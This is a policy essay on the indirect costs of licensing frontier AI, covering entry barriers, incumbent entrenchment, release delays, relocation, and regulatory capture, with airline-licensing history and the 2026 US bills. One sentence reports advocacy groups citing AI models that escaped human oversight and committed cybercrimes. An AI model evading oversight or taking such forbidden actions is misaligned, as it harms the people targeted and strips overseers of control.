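# The indirect costs of licensing frontier AI: entry barriers, entrenched incumbents, delay and relocation

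## What frontier AI licensing is and which of its costs are indirect

Frontier AI licensing requires a company to get permission from a public authority before it may train or release a frontier AI model. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the developers who train them, at present a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The idea reached mainstream politics in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI openly advocated it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. As of December 2026, it is the subject of a bill in the US Senate. Supporters want a way to stop a dangerous model before it reaches the public. Critics reply that licensing is expensive and that much of the burden falls on people who never apply for a license,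 such as founders who give up on their companies and users who wait longer for new models.

Who would need a licence depends on how the law defines a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that set out the proposal in most detail, defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. This definition ties the rule to its purpose, but somebody has to judge a model's dangers before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. A threshold of computing power (the paper mentions 10^26 operations in training) is simpler, and a developer can check it in advance. It also spares small companies, since anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford compliance. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and dangerous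 models will gradually start to fall below a fixed threshold.

### Licences and weaker rules

Licensing, in the strict sense, makes an activity unlawful until a public authority permits it. It differs from every weaker rule in that a developer cannot release a model if the regulator does nothing.

Disclosure duties are weaker than licensing because a developer must give the public or the state information but need not wait for approval. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Liability lets a developer release a model without permission but makes it pay if a court finds that the model did harm. Voluntary testing leaves the decision to the company. To close that gap, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for a law requiring independent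 monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

Even compulsory testing is not necessarily a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework in which every frontier model must be evaluated before release by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government might also have the power to block releases, in which case a release would be lawful unless an official ordered against it.

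These distinctions determine who is harmed when a regulator is slow. With too few examiners, a licensing office keeps developers and their customers waiting, while an office that can only block models lets them go out unexamined, and the public bears the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about the CAISI framework, whose strength would depend on the agency's staffing.

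Licences also differ in what they permit. A banking licence covers the firm, which can then open accounts without further permission, while a drug approval covers one product, so the manufacturer must apply again for the next. Model approval is the AI equivalent of drug approval, with the developer needing permission for each model before training or release instead of holding a single licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for schemes that make companies demonstrate safety before they proceed. It considers requiring approval for training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and offering access through an API, which lets other software use a model that stays on the developer's machines. The paper draws on American precedents. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately,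 the manufacture of copies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it.

The costs depend a good deal on whether regulators license developers or approve individual models. A developer licence mainly affects the decision to start a company, while model approval delays each release, and frontier developers release new models several times a year.

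### The case for a licence, and the case against

Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, start from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. Capabilities can appear unexpectedly in training, and users continue to discover more after release. For example, simply telling a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its performance. Safeguards against misuse help, but determined users have found ways around them. Models can also spread beyond the developer's control. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, people posted the weights on several websites within a week. Fining the developer at that point would not recover the model. These problems are the basis of the argument for requiring permission in advance, as in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking.

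They would consider extending the requirement back to development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. There are precedents for this too. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and undergo security checks and inspections.

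The argument for licensing rests more on the irreversibility of the harm than on its size. Where a developer keeps a model on its own machines and can quickly withdraw access, penalties after the fact remain largely effective, at least against misuse that someone detects in time. The case for a licence is strongest for models whose weights are public or poorly guarded, and for harms that are over before anyone can react. Anderljung and colleagues would limit licensing further, to the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches look inadequate, and they thought that imposing it on the systems of 2023 might be excessive.

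In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate, citing models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for a licence by name, and lawmakers could meet all their requests without creating one.

The 2023 white paper itself contains much of the case against licensing. It warns that a licensing regime could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, that the industry could steer regulation towards its own interests (regulatory capture), and that companies could move to jurisdictions with lighter rules. It also warns that the burden could fall on research into reliability and safety, which would worsen the problem that regulation is meant to solve.

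Together, these effects mean that a licence might make the world poorer without making it safer. This could happen if the riskiest work moved to a country with no review, the remaining firms faced fewer competitors, and safety researchers outside those firms could not get permission to train the models they need. The mistake would also be hard to notice. Approving a harmful model leads to an inquiry, but nobody complains on behalf of a company that never formed, so officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to refuse or stall. Mark and Scher regard approval regulation as sound policy, but warn that administrative procedure may prove too slow for AI. They also write that an AI scheme would necessarily have the agility that earlier approval regimes lacked, which seems to be more a hope than a finding.

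Anderljung and colleagues reply that rules could apply to the models people in a country may use, rather than to where the developer has its offices. A company would then gain little by moving abroad unless it was willing to give up that market. Subsidies could help small applicants, and licensing only a few of the most advanced models might help smaller companies, which could build products on those models with more confidence. They also argue that an unregulated disaster would cause a backlash against innovation. They are right to offer these replies tentatively, because each is a prediction about how large some cost will be. The disagreement is therefore about the size of these costs and how much of the risk a licence would remove.

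### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills to regulate frontier AI are before the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on what a developer must do before releasing a model.

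Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would create a licence in the strict sense, in the form of model approval. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the assessment. Hashim and colleagues remark that the Act would in effect write the Trump administration's existing 2026 release controls into law.

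The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow. On this description, the draft falls short of licensing, because developers would not need permission to release a model. In practice the difference may be slight, since few companies would release a model that had just failed a government evaluation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the sponsors' outline in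 November, presents the power to halt models as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues judge this the strongest of the three bills, so a bill that does not require a licence can still be stricter than one that does.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not create a licence for developers. The original version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, required published descriptions of models, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties scaled to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It did license the outside organisations that would check developers' safety frameworks, explains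 Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), violations carried penalties of up to $10 million each per day, and if the government ordered a restriction on a model, the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. A licence for developers would put the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show that the model is safe enough. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

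### Direct and indirect costs

Calder, a hypothetical developer with revenue of $4 billion a year, operates in a country that has just introduced model approval. For its next model, it pays a fee of $3 million, which covers the regulator's examiners, and spends $12 million on the required tests and $5 million on lawyers, staff and paperwork. The total of $20 million is the direct cost, which is what applicants and the regulator spend on fees, tests, staff and paperwork, and all of it can be traced in their accounts.

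Indirect costs are losses to society from the way licensing changes entry, competition, timing and location, and they don't appear in Calder's accounts. Two of Calder's engineers had planned to start a rival and could have raised $60 million. Approval would have taken $20 million of that before the first sale, with no guarantee of success, so their investors withdrew. The rival never applied, so its own direct cost was zero. For Calder, $20 million is half of one per cent of a year's revenue. The approval cost is a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than established firms. If it deters newcomers for years, the result is entrenchment, the lasting protection of established firms from competitors.

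Calder finishes its model in March and receives approval in November. Users lose eight months of the model's benefits, minus what they got from the next best product. Because of the delay, Calder then moves a research team to a country that doesn't require a licence. The home country loses the team's work and taxes. The world loses much less because the research continues elsewhere, but the risk continues too, and the home country's regulator can no longer oversee it.

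Calder's extra profit should not be added to these costs, because it is a transfer from users to Calder's owners and leaves society as a whole no poorer. Economists measure users' benefit from a product by consumer surplus, the value they receive beyond what they pay. Suppose a subscription to Calder's model costs $20 a month, and one subscriber would have paid up to $50. Her surplus is $30. Facing no rival, Calder raises the price to $35. Her surplus falls by $15 a month, and Calder's owners gain that amount.

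The loss comes from a different customer, who valued the service at $25 and now cancels. If serving him costs Calder $10 a month, his subscription created $15 of monthly value, $5 for him and $10 for Calder, which nobody now receives. Society would lose more if Calder, free of competition, improved its product more slowly or spent money lobbying to keep the barrier. A transfer may still be objectionable because it is unfair or because it concentrates power in the way that Anderljung and colleagues fear. But an estimate that counts the whole rise in Calder's profits as a social cost will be too high, sometimes by a wide margin. A missing rival and a late product also both reduce consumer surplus, so adding separate estimates of the two may count the same users' losses twice.

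Licensing is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe without it is at least the break-even probability, at which the expected benefit of licensing equals its full cost. The same reasoning applies to household fire protection. A system that costs $500 a year and would certainly prevent a fire doing $100,000 of damage is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a fire is at least one in 200. If the system also causes $500 of inconvenience a year, the chance must be at least one in 100. If it also stops only half of such fires, the chance must be at least one in 50. The indirect costs of licensing are like the inconvenience, and leaving them out makes licensing seem worthwhile at too low a probability of catastrophe.

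### Why the evidence comes mostly from other industries

Measuring an indirect cost means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is often a natural experiment, which compares groups covered and not covered by a rule change that researchers did not control. Researchers might compare firms just above the size at which a duty applies with firms just below it, or a country that adopts a law with a neighbour that does not. If the two groups followed similar trends before the change and diverged afterwards, the rule is a plausible cause. But if the rule also changes conditions for the group it does not cover, for example because customers move to exempt firms, the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect on society.

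Frontier AI itself provides little evidence about the indirect costs of licensing. American release controls date only from 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, too few to separate statistically the effect of a rule from the fortunes of one company. Most of the evidence must therefore come from industries that have had comparable rules for decades.

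A good comparison would share four features with frontier AI under a licence. Permission must come before the act, since otherwise there is no wait to measure. Fixed costs must be high, because a licence fee adds little to the barriers facing a company that already needs billions of dollars for computing, while the same fee might keep people out of a trade that requires only a van and a ladder. The technology must change fast, so that the loss from a year's delay is greater than that of using the same old product for another year. The harms must be rare and large, because a regulator can learn from frequent small harms and adjust the rule, but years without a catastrophe that has never happened prove little about whether the licence is working.

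No industry has all four features. Nuclear power requires prior permission, has enormous fixed costs and rarely has disasters, but reactor designs change over decades. Banks need a charter before they open, and banking crises are rare and very costly, but a small bank needs far less capital than a frontier developer. New drugs need approval and expensive trials, and the science moves quickly, but a bad drug usually harms patients one at a time, in numbers that a regulator can count. Data protection and securities laws mostly require no permission. They do provide some of the cleaner natural experiments on how compliance costs affect small firms, so they are useful for studying the fixed cost of an AI licence but of little use for studying the wait for approval.

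## What economic models predict about licences, entry and delay

A company deciding whether to build a frontier model compares what it expects to earn with what it must spend. Licensing changes both sides of that comparison, because an applicant pays for the application, may meet a refusal, and makes its first sale later. Economists express the decision as an entry condition. A firm enters if

p × V / (1 + r)^t > D + L

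where V is the profit it expects from the model once on sale, p is the chance of approval, t is the wait in years, r is the yearly return its investors require, D is the cost of development and L is the cost of getting the licence.

Suppose some founders can develop a model for $100 million and expect it to earn $200 million. If no licence is required, they go ahead. Suppose the government then requires a licence that costs $50 million, takes six months to obtain and is granted to four in five applicants. The risk of refusal cuts expected earnings to $160 million, and if investors require a 20% annual return, the wait reduces the present value of those earnings to $146 million. Costs rise to $150 million, so the founders give up. The project would still have been worthwhile with any two of the three burdens, so a government that examined the fee, the refusal rate and the wait separately would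 find each tolerable.

This calculation assumes that the founders spend the $100 million before they hear from the regulator. If the decision comes before training, a refused applicant keeps that money, and the condition becomes p × (V − D) / (1 + r)^t > L. The left side is then $73 million, which is more than the $50 million cost of the licence, so the founders apply. But the regulator is worse off, because it has to decide before there is a model to test.

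### Why a fixed cost favours large developers

An approval cost of $50 million adds 0.5% to the cost of a $10 billion development programme and 50% to that of a $100 million programme. For a $5 million programme, approval would cost ten times as much as development. A developer with ten million subscribers can recover the $50 million by charging each of them $5, while a developer with 100,000 would need to charge $500.

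The disadvantage depends on the cost staying the same whatever the applicant's size. Fees in proportion to revenue would remove part of it, but testing a small company's model may cost as much as testing a large one's. (The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American accounting law, has given economists a chance to measure how compliance costs vary with size.)

Established firms can even profit from a rule that raises their own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed an industry in which one dominant firm sets the price and many small competitors follow it. If a rule makes the small firms' output more expensive, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It follows from their set-up that, while the dominant firm's output stays the same, the price rises by

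m / (1 + e / (s × k))

where m is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), e and s are the percentage responses of demand and of the small firms' supply to a 1% change in price, and k is the small firms' share of the market. Suppose k is 40%, s is 2 and e is 0.5. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by 62 cents, so the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers are more willing to do without the product and e is 2, the price rises by only 29 cents.

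In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) mention an American case in which an industry-wide wage contract cost small, labour-intensive firms more than it cost the dominant ones, which relied more on capital. They add that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They emphasise that a dominant firm can gain from raising its rivals' costs even if those rivals stay in the market.

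The cost of a licence is mostly fixed, however, so it has little effect on marginal cost and affects prices mainly by changing the number of firms. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, model this case and find that a firm may gain even when its own fixed costs rise as much as everyone else's. Suppose each of three identical developers earns $225 million a year before fixed costs. Each would earn $400 million if there were two of them and $144 million if there were four. Each has fixed costs of $180 million, so the market can support three, and each makes a profit of $45 million. A licence costing $50 million a year raises fixed costs to $230 million, which is more than each of the three earns. One leaves, and the other two make a profit of $170 million each, nearly four times what they made before, although both pay for the licence in full. If the licence cost $40 million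 instead, all three would stay and make a profit of $5 million each.

An increase just large enough to push out one firm is sure to pay if each additional competitor reduces profits per firm by less than the one before, as in most standard models of competition, and it may pay even where that is not so. The analysis assumes that firms can avoid the fixed cost by leaving and know at least roughly how large the increase will be. And a developer that campaigns for a licence needs some assurance that a rival will be the one to go. Hviid and Olczak argue that the campaign itself provides this, since a firm would hardly push for a cost that it did not intend to stay and pay. (Whether industries do in fact seek out regulation, as the economist George Stigler held, is a separate matter.)

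### Whether computing costs already keep newcomers out

A licence can only deter companies that could otherwise have entered. If it applied above 10^26 training operations, the threshold mentioned in the 2023 white paper, it would have covered very few models at first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, dates the first model above that threshold to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts rely on outside estimates of the computing used in training.

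*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a formula for roughly estimating the cost of such a model: the number of operations, divided by the number a chip performs in an hour, times the hourly rent. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips that run at 15 to 35% of maximum speed in the main phase of training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million, and about $225 million at 25% of maximum speed and $2 an hour. But companies spend far more on experiments than on the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. At those shares, a company just above the threshold with a $225 million final run would spend roughly $1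 billion to $2.3 billion on research computing, and a $50 million licence would add 2 to 5%.

A $50 million licence would add a trivial amount to the leading developers' costs. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, though this covers more than training. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $50 million about every half a day. The same licence would have added 23% to the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, and 35% to the $141 million that MiniMax spent.

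At the frontier, the capital requirement is a much higher barrier than the licence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Training is expensive but each additional answer costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. Their 2024 revision of the paper refers more cautiously to a tendency towards concentration. If they are right, a licence required only for frontier models would exclude hardly any firms that computing costs had not already excluded.

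Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that fixed costs should be compared with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, but OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Later figures fit this argument. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Goldstein and Salib also note that Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic then overtook it.

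Goldstein and Salib's main argument concerns companies about six months behind the leaders. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for a little over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that now that the research exists, anyone can train an equally good model for about $5 million.

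It is less clear how much these followers restrain the leaders. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But revenue can understate competition, because a company that gives its models away will have little revenue however many people use them.

Both papers predict strong competition behind the frontier, and this matters more for licensing than the dispute about monopoly. A rule that covered only the leaders would leave the followers free to compete, but one that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would gradually reach them. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost $12.5 million in two years, and a $50 million licence would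 go from half the training cost to four times it. Exempting the followers avoids this, but if the original model was dangerous, a cheaper model with the same abilities is probably dangerous too.

### What a wait takes from a short-lived product

Delay is probably a larger burden than fees. If rivals' releases end a model's useful life after six months, a 30-day wait for a licence uses up a sixth of that life, and a wait of 60 to 90 days uses up a third to a half. A drug protected from copies for another twelve years would lose less than 1% of that time to a 30-day wait.

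Six months may be too long an estimate. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) counts 127 days between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2, which it treats as GPT-5's successor. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5 within three months.

| Product life | Share lost to a 30-day wait | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 127 days | 24% | 47% | 71% |
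| A model that lasts six months | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| A drug with twelve protected years left | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in those 127 days after paying for the computing that served its users. If those earnings were spread evenly, losing 30 days would cost about $470 million, over nine times the $50 million approval cost. The true loss would be smaller, because the $2 billion comes from all of OpenAI's products and the company would keep selling the older ones. A start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing else to sell, so delay, like the fee, is harder on newcomers. Even OpenAI has little room for lost earnings, since it spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release, more than it earned back during the model's life.

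All these percentages are based on the assumption that a model becomes obsolete on the same date even if it is released late. That is reasonable if only some developers have to wait. If every competitor waits 30 days, the release that makes a model obsolete also arrives 30 days late, so each model still has its full time on the market. Developers' income is postponed once, and they lose little else. Users still get every improvement a month late, so a uniform wait may harm the public much more than companies' accounts suggest.

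Delays can also accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose developers need each model to help build the next, a generation takes six months, and the rule forbids even internal use until approval. A 30-day wait stretches the cycle to about seven months, and the tenth generation arrives ten months late. If developers can keep working on the next model during the review, the lag stays at one month. Whether a licence applies to internal use could therefore matter more than how long the review takes.

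### How licensing could raise demand or reduce racing

In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a rule that raises costs and prices makes society poorer if demand stays the same. If the rule also increases demand, as a licence might by certifying quality, the result could go either way. Suppose half the AI models on offer to hospitals are safe and worth $100 per patient, and the other half are worthless. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most $50 per patient, so a developer whose safe model costs $60 per patient to supply stays out of the market. If only safe models can get a licence, hospitals will pay up to $100 for a licensed model, and the developer can enter as long as the licence costs less than $40 per patient.

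This works only if buyers cannot judge safety themselves and the regulator can. A voluntary certificate might work equally well, and the benefit would then be no reason to ban uncertified models. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue without a formal model that firms may need safety systems to win trust, and that established firms which have already invested in them would be more credible. An independent licence could give a newcomer some of that credibility. But Azoulay and colleagues warn that if the leading firms write the standard, they may make entry harder for later firms.

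A market with fewer competitors might also be safer. Vipra and Korinek suggest in their 2023 paper that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that concentration could relieve this pressure. A developer that spends another month on tests loses a month's profit from the new model, and if it has a close rival, it may also lose customers permanently. On this view, some of the entry that a licence prevents would have done harm.

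The argument holds only if the remaining developers stop racing, but two equally strong companies may race as hard as five. Developers abroad would not be covered by the licence and would have no reason to slow down. Even a monopolist considers only its own losses, and a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that in a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. Vipra and Korinek also list dangers of concentration, including the risk that a flaw in one widely used model would affect the whole economy at once.

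The effect on innovation is similarly uncertain. Azoulay and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition because firms with too few competitors have little reason to take risks on research and firms with too many cannot earn enough to pay for it. Goldstein and Salib think today's frontier of roughly four firms may be near the peak, partly because followers soon compete away the leaders' profits. A licensing requirement that removed those followers could harm innovation more than one that removed a frontier firm.

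These models predict only the direction of each effect, and that direction often depends on quantities nobody has measured for AI. In the example with three developers, a $10 million difference in the licence cost determined whether the established firms gained or lost. The models also don't estimate how many founders are so close to breaking even that a licence would stop them.

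## Regulatory capture in licensing history and in AI policy

A firm that gains when its rivals' costs rise has a reason to campaign for licensing. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that firms act on such reasons, because the state can keep newcomers out of a market or hold prices up. He thought that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for its own benefit. This idea came to be known as "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

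His explanation depends on who has enough at stake to get involved. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and passes the money to five firms. Each firm gains $20 million a year and can afford good lobbyists to defend the rule. A customer would save only $1 a year if the rule were repealed, which is hardly worth the time it takes to read about it. Five firms can also agree to share the cost of a campaign, while each of 100 million customers can leave the work to the others. In return for the rule, the firms give politicians votes, campaign contributions and later jobs.

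In the economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 extension of this theory, regulators serve other groups as well as producers. A regulator who wants votes would rarely give an industry everything, because a small price cut can please many voters while barely annoying the industry. For example, a monopolist with no running costs sells to 50 customers at $50, its most profitable price, and earns $2,500. At $45 it would sell to 55 customers and earn $2,475. The price cut would cost the firm $25 and benefit customers by about $260.

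Peltzman also found a mistake in the 1962 study that started economists measuring the effects of regulation. In that study, Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulation and found a difference of less than 5%. Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they had miscoded a variable. The corrected estimate was that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter, but it was still not statistically significant.

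Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, was surprised that industry representatives feared he might remove costly ones. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) compares them to the bootleggers who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere, but holds that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied alone. This doesn't follow, because who profits from Sunday closing doesn't determine whether it reduces drunkenness. Similarly, if a licence prevented a disaster, that benefit would count even if the licence also increased OpenAI's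 profits.

### Lobbying, expertise and jobs

Lobbying is the most visible form of influence. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to a count cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

A company can also influence officials who have only asked it for help. Lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to the people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI these are the dominant companies, which have their own interests. The companies choose what to disclose and which questions to discuss. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with the companies was like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

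Regulatory capture can also occur when staff move between government and industry. An official who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to offend it, and a former official has useful contacts in government. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This may be a coincidence, but such connections make people suspicious.

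An AI licensing office would be especially exposed to the last two. Its examiners would have to judge models that only a handful of companies know how to build, and many of the best candidates for the job would come from those companies and might want to return. Refusing to hire them would protect the office's independence but make it less competent.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) traces the system to the Depression, when airline executives and policymakers wanted the government to replace the "chaos" of competition. The 16 existing national airlines, known as trunk carriers, kept their routes automatically. A trunk carrier that wanted to fly another's route had to show that it would not harm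 the airline already there.

The Board never admitted another trunk carrier. Between 1950 and the late 1970s, 79 airlines applied, often to offer lower fares, and the Board approved none, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. It did admit some small local airlines, mainly on routes that fed passengers to the trunk carriers, but in 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of domestic traffic. By then, mergers had reduced the 16 trunk carriers to 11, although traffic had grown by about 15% a year.

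The federal government did not control fares on flights within a single state, so fares in California gave some idea of what competition might have done. In the mid-1960s, the cheapest flight from Boston to Washington cost $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter, on the same type of modern aircraft.

Yet the protected airlines did not make unusual profits. Since they could not compete on price, they competed with newer planes, better meals and above all more flights, until their costs rose to match their fares. By the early 1970s, the average plane was less than half full, whereas California's airlines had filled 71% of their seats in the early 1960s. When the Board raised fares to help the industry, the airlines added more flights and their costs rose again. Much of what passengers overpaid therefore went to flying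 empty seats rather than to shareholders. This was a loss to society, except insofar as passengers valued the extra room and choice of times.

Congress ended the system with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. By 1984, 47 new airlines had entered. Between 1984 and 1987, 48 airlines, old and new, left the industry, and only seven of the newcomers were still flying in 1990. The most successful low-cost airline was Southwest, which had started by flying only within Texas, outside the Board's jurisdiction. Fares are substantially lower on routes where low-cost airlines compete.

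The effect of deregulation on fares as a whole is much harder to measure. After inflation, fares per mile fell by 2.1% a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0% a year in the decade after. Borenstein and Rose therefore compare actual fares with those from the Board's own cost formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates. In 2011, passengers paid 26% less than the formula fare, a gain of about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes that planes are 55% full, and in 2011 they were 83% full. If planes would have been that full under regulation too, the formula fare drops by 27% and the gain disappears. Assuming they would have been is generous to the Board, whose rules had encouraged airlines to fly half-empty planes. Even with decades of unusually detailed data, estimates of what this licensing system would have cost passengers range from nothing to tens of billions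 of dollars a year.

### The test of Carpenter and Moss

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They would require an accuser to do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in terms that others could challenge;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

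Neither a firm's support for a rule nor its profit from one is enough to meet this test, because every regulation makes somebody better off. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly would gain from a law that made its rivals do the same, and it might lobby for that law, but the law could still be a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's related point that rules that improve safety on balance can still favour large firms.

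A prediction of capture doesn't prove that capture happened. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter proves only what Olney expected.

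They think the CAB may come closer than any other American case to meeting the standard, but they still find the industry's role hard to prove. The airlines certainly wanted protection. One executive asked Congress in 1938 for relief from "destructive competition", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But many officials also feared such competition and wanted strong airlines for national defence. Congress told the Board to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and a similar double role later led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Board might have turned away all 79 applicants without any pressure from the airlines. A licensing law can therefore entrench established firms even if nobody captures the regulator.

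Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or completely replacing it. They suspect that weak capture is common, and their contributors, who studied a range of mostly American agencies, found that industry influence was limited. Weak capture is a reason to expect less from licensing, but not to reject it.

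Case histories like the CAB's show how licensing can shut out newcomers for decades, but not how often it does, because historians tend to pick notorious agencies. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of agencies chosen without regard to how they turned out. Richard Posner complained in 1974 that research on capture had not been systematic, and Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* calls the weakness of the evidence an open secret in the field.

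### Accusations against AI companies

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI models. Critics suspected him of trying to shut out competitors. That may have been his aim, but Congress passed no licensing law, so there was no policy shift to attribute to him.

Wei and colleagues asked policy experts about regulatory capture in 17 interviews in early 2024. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy, and most worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic now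 takes in billions of dollars a quarter. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

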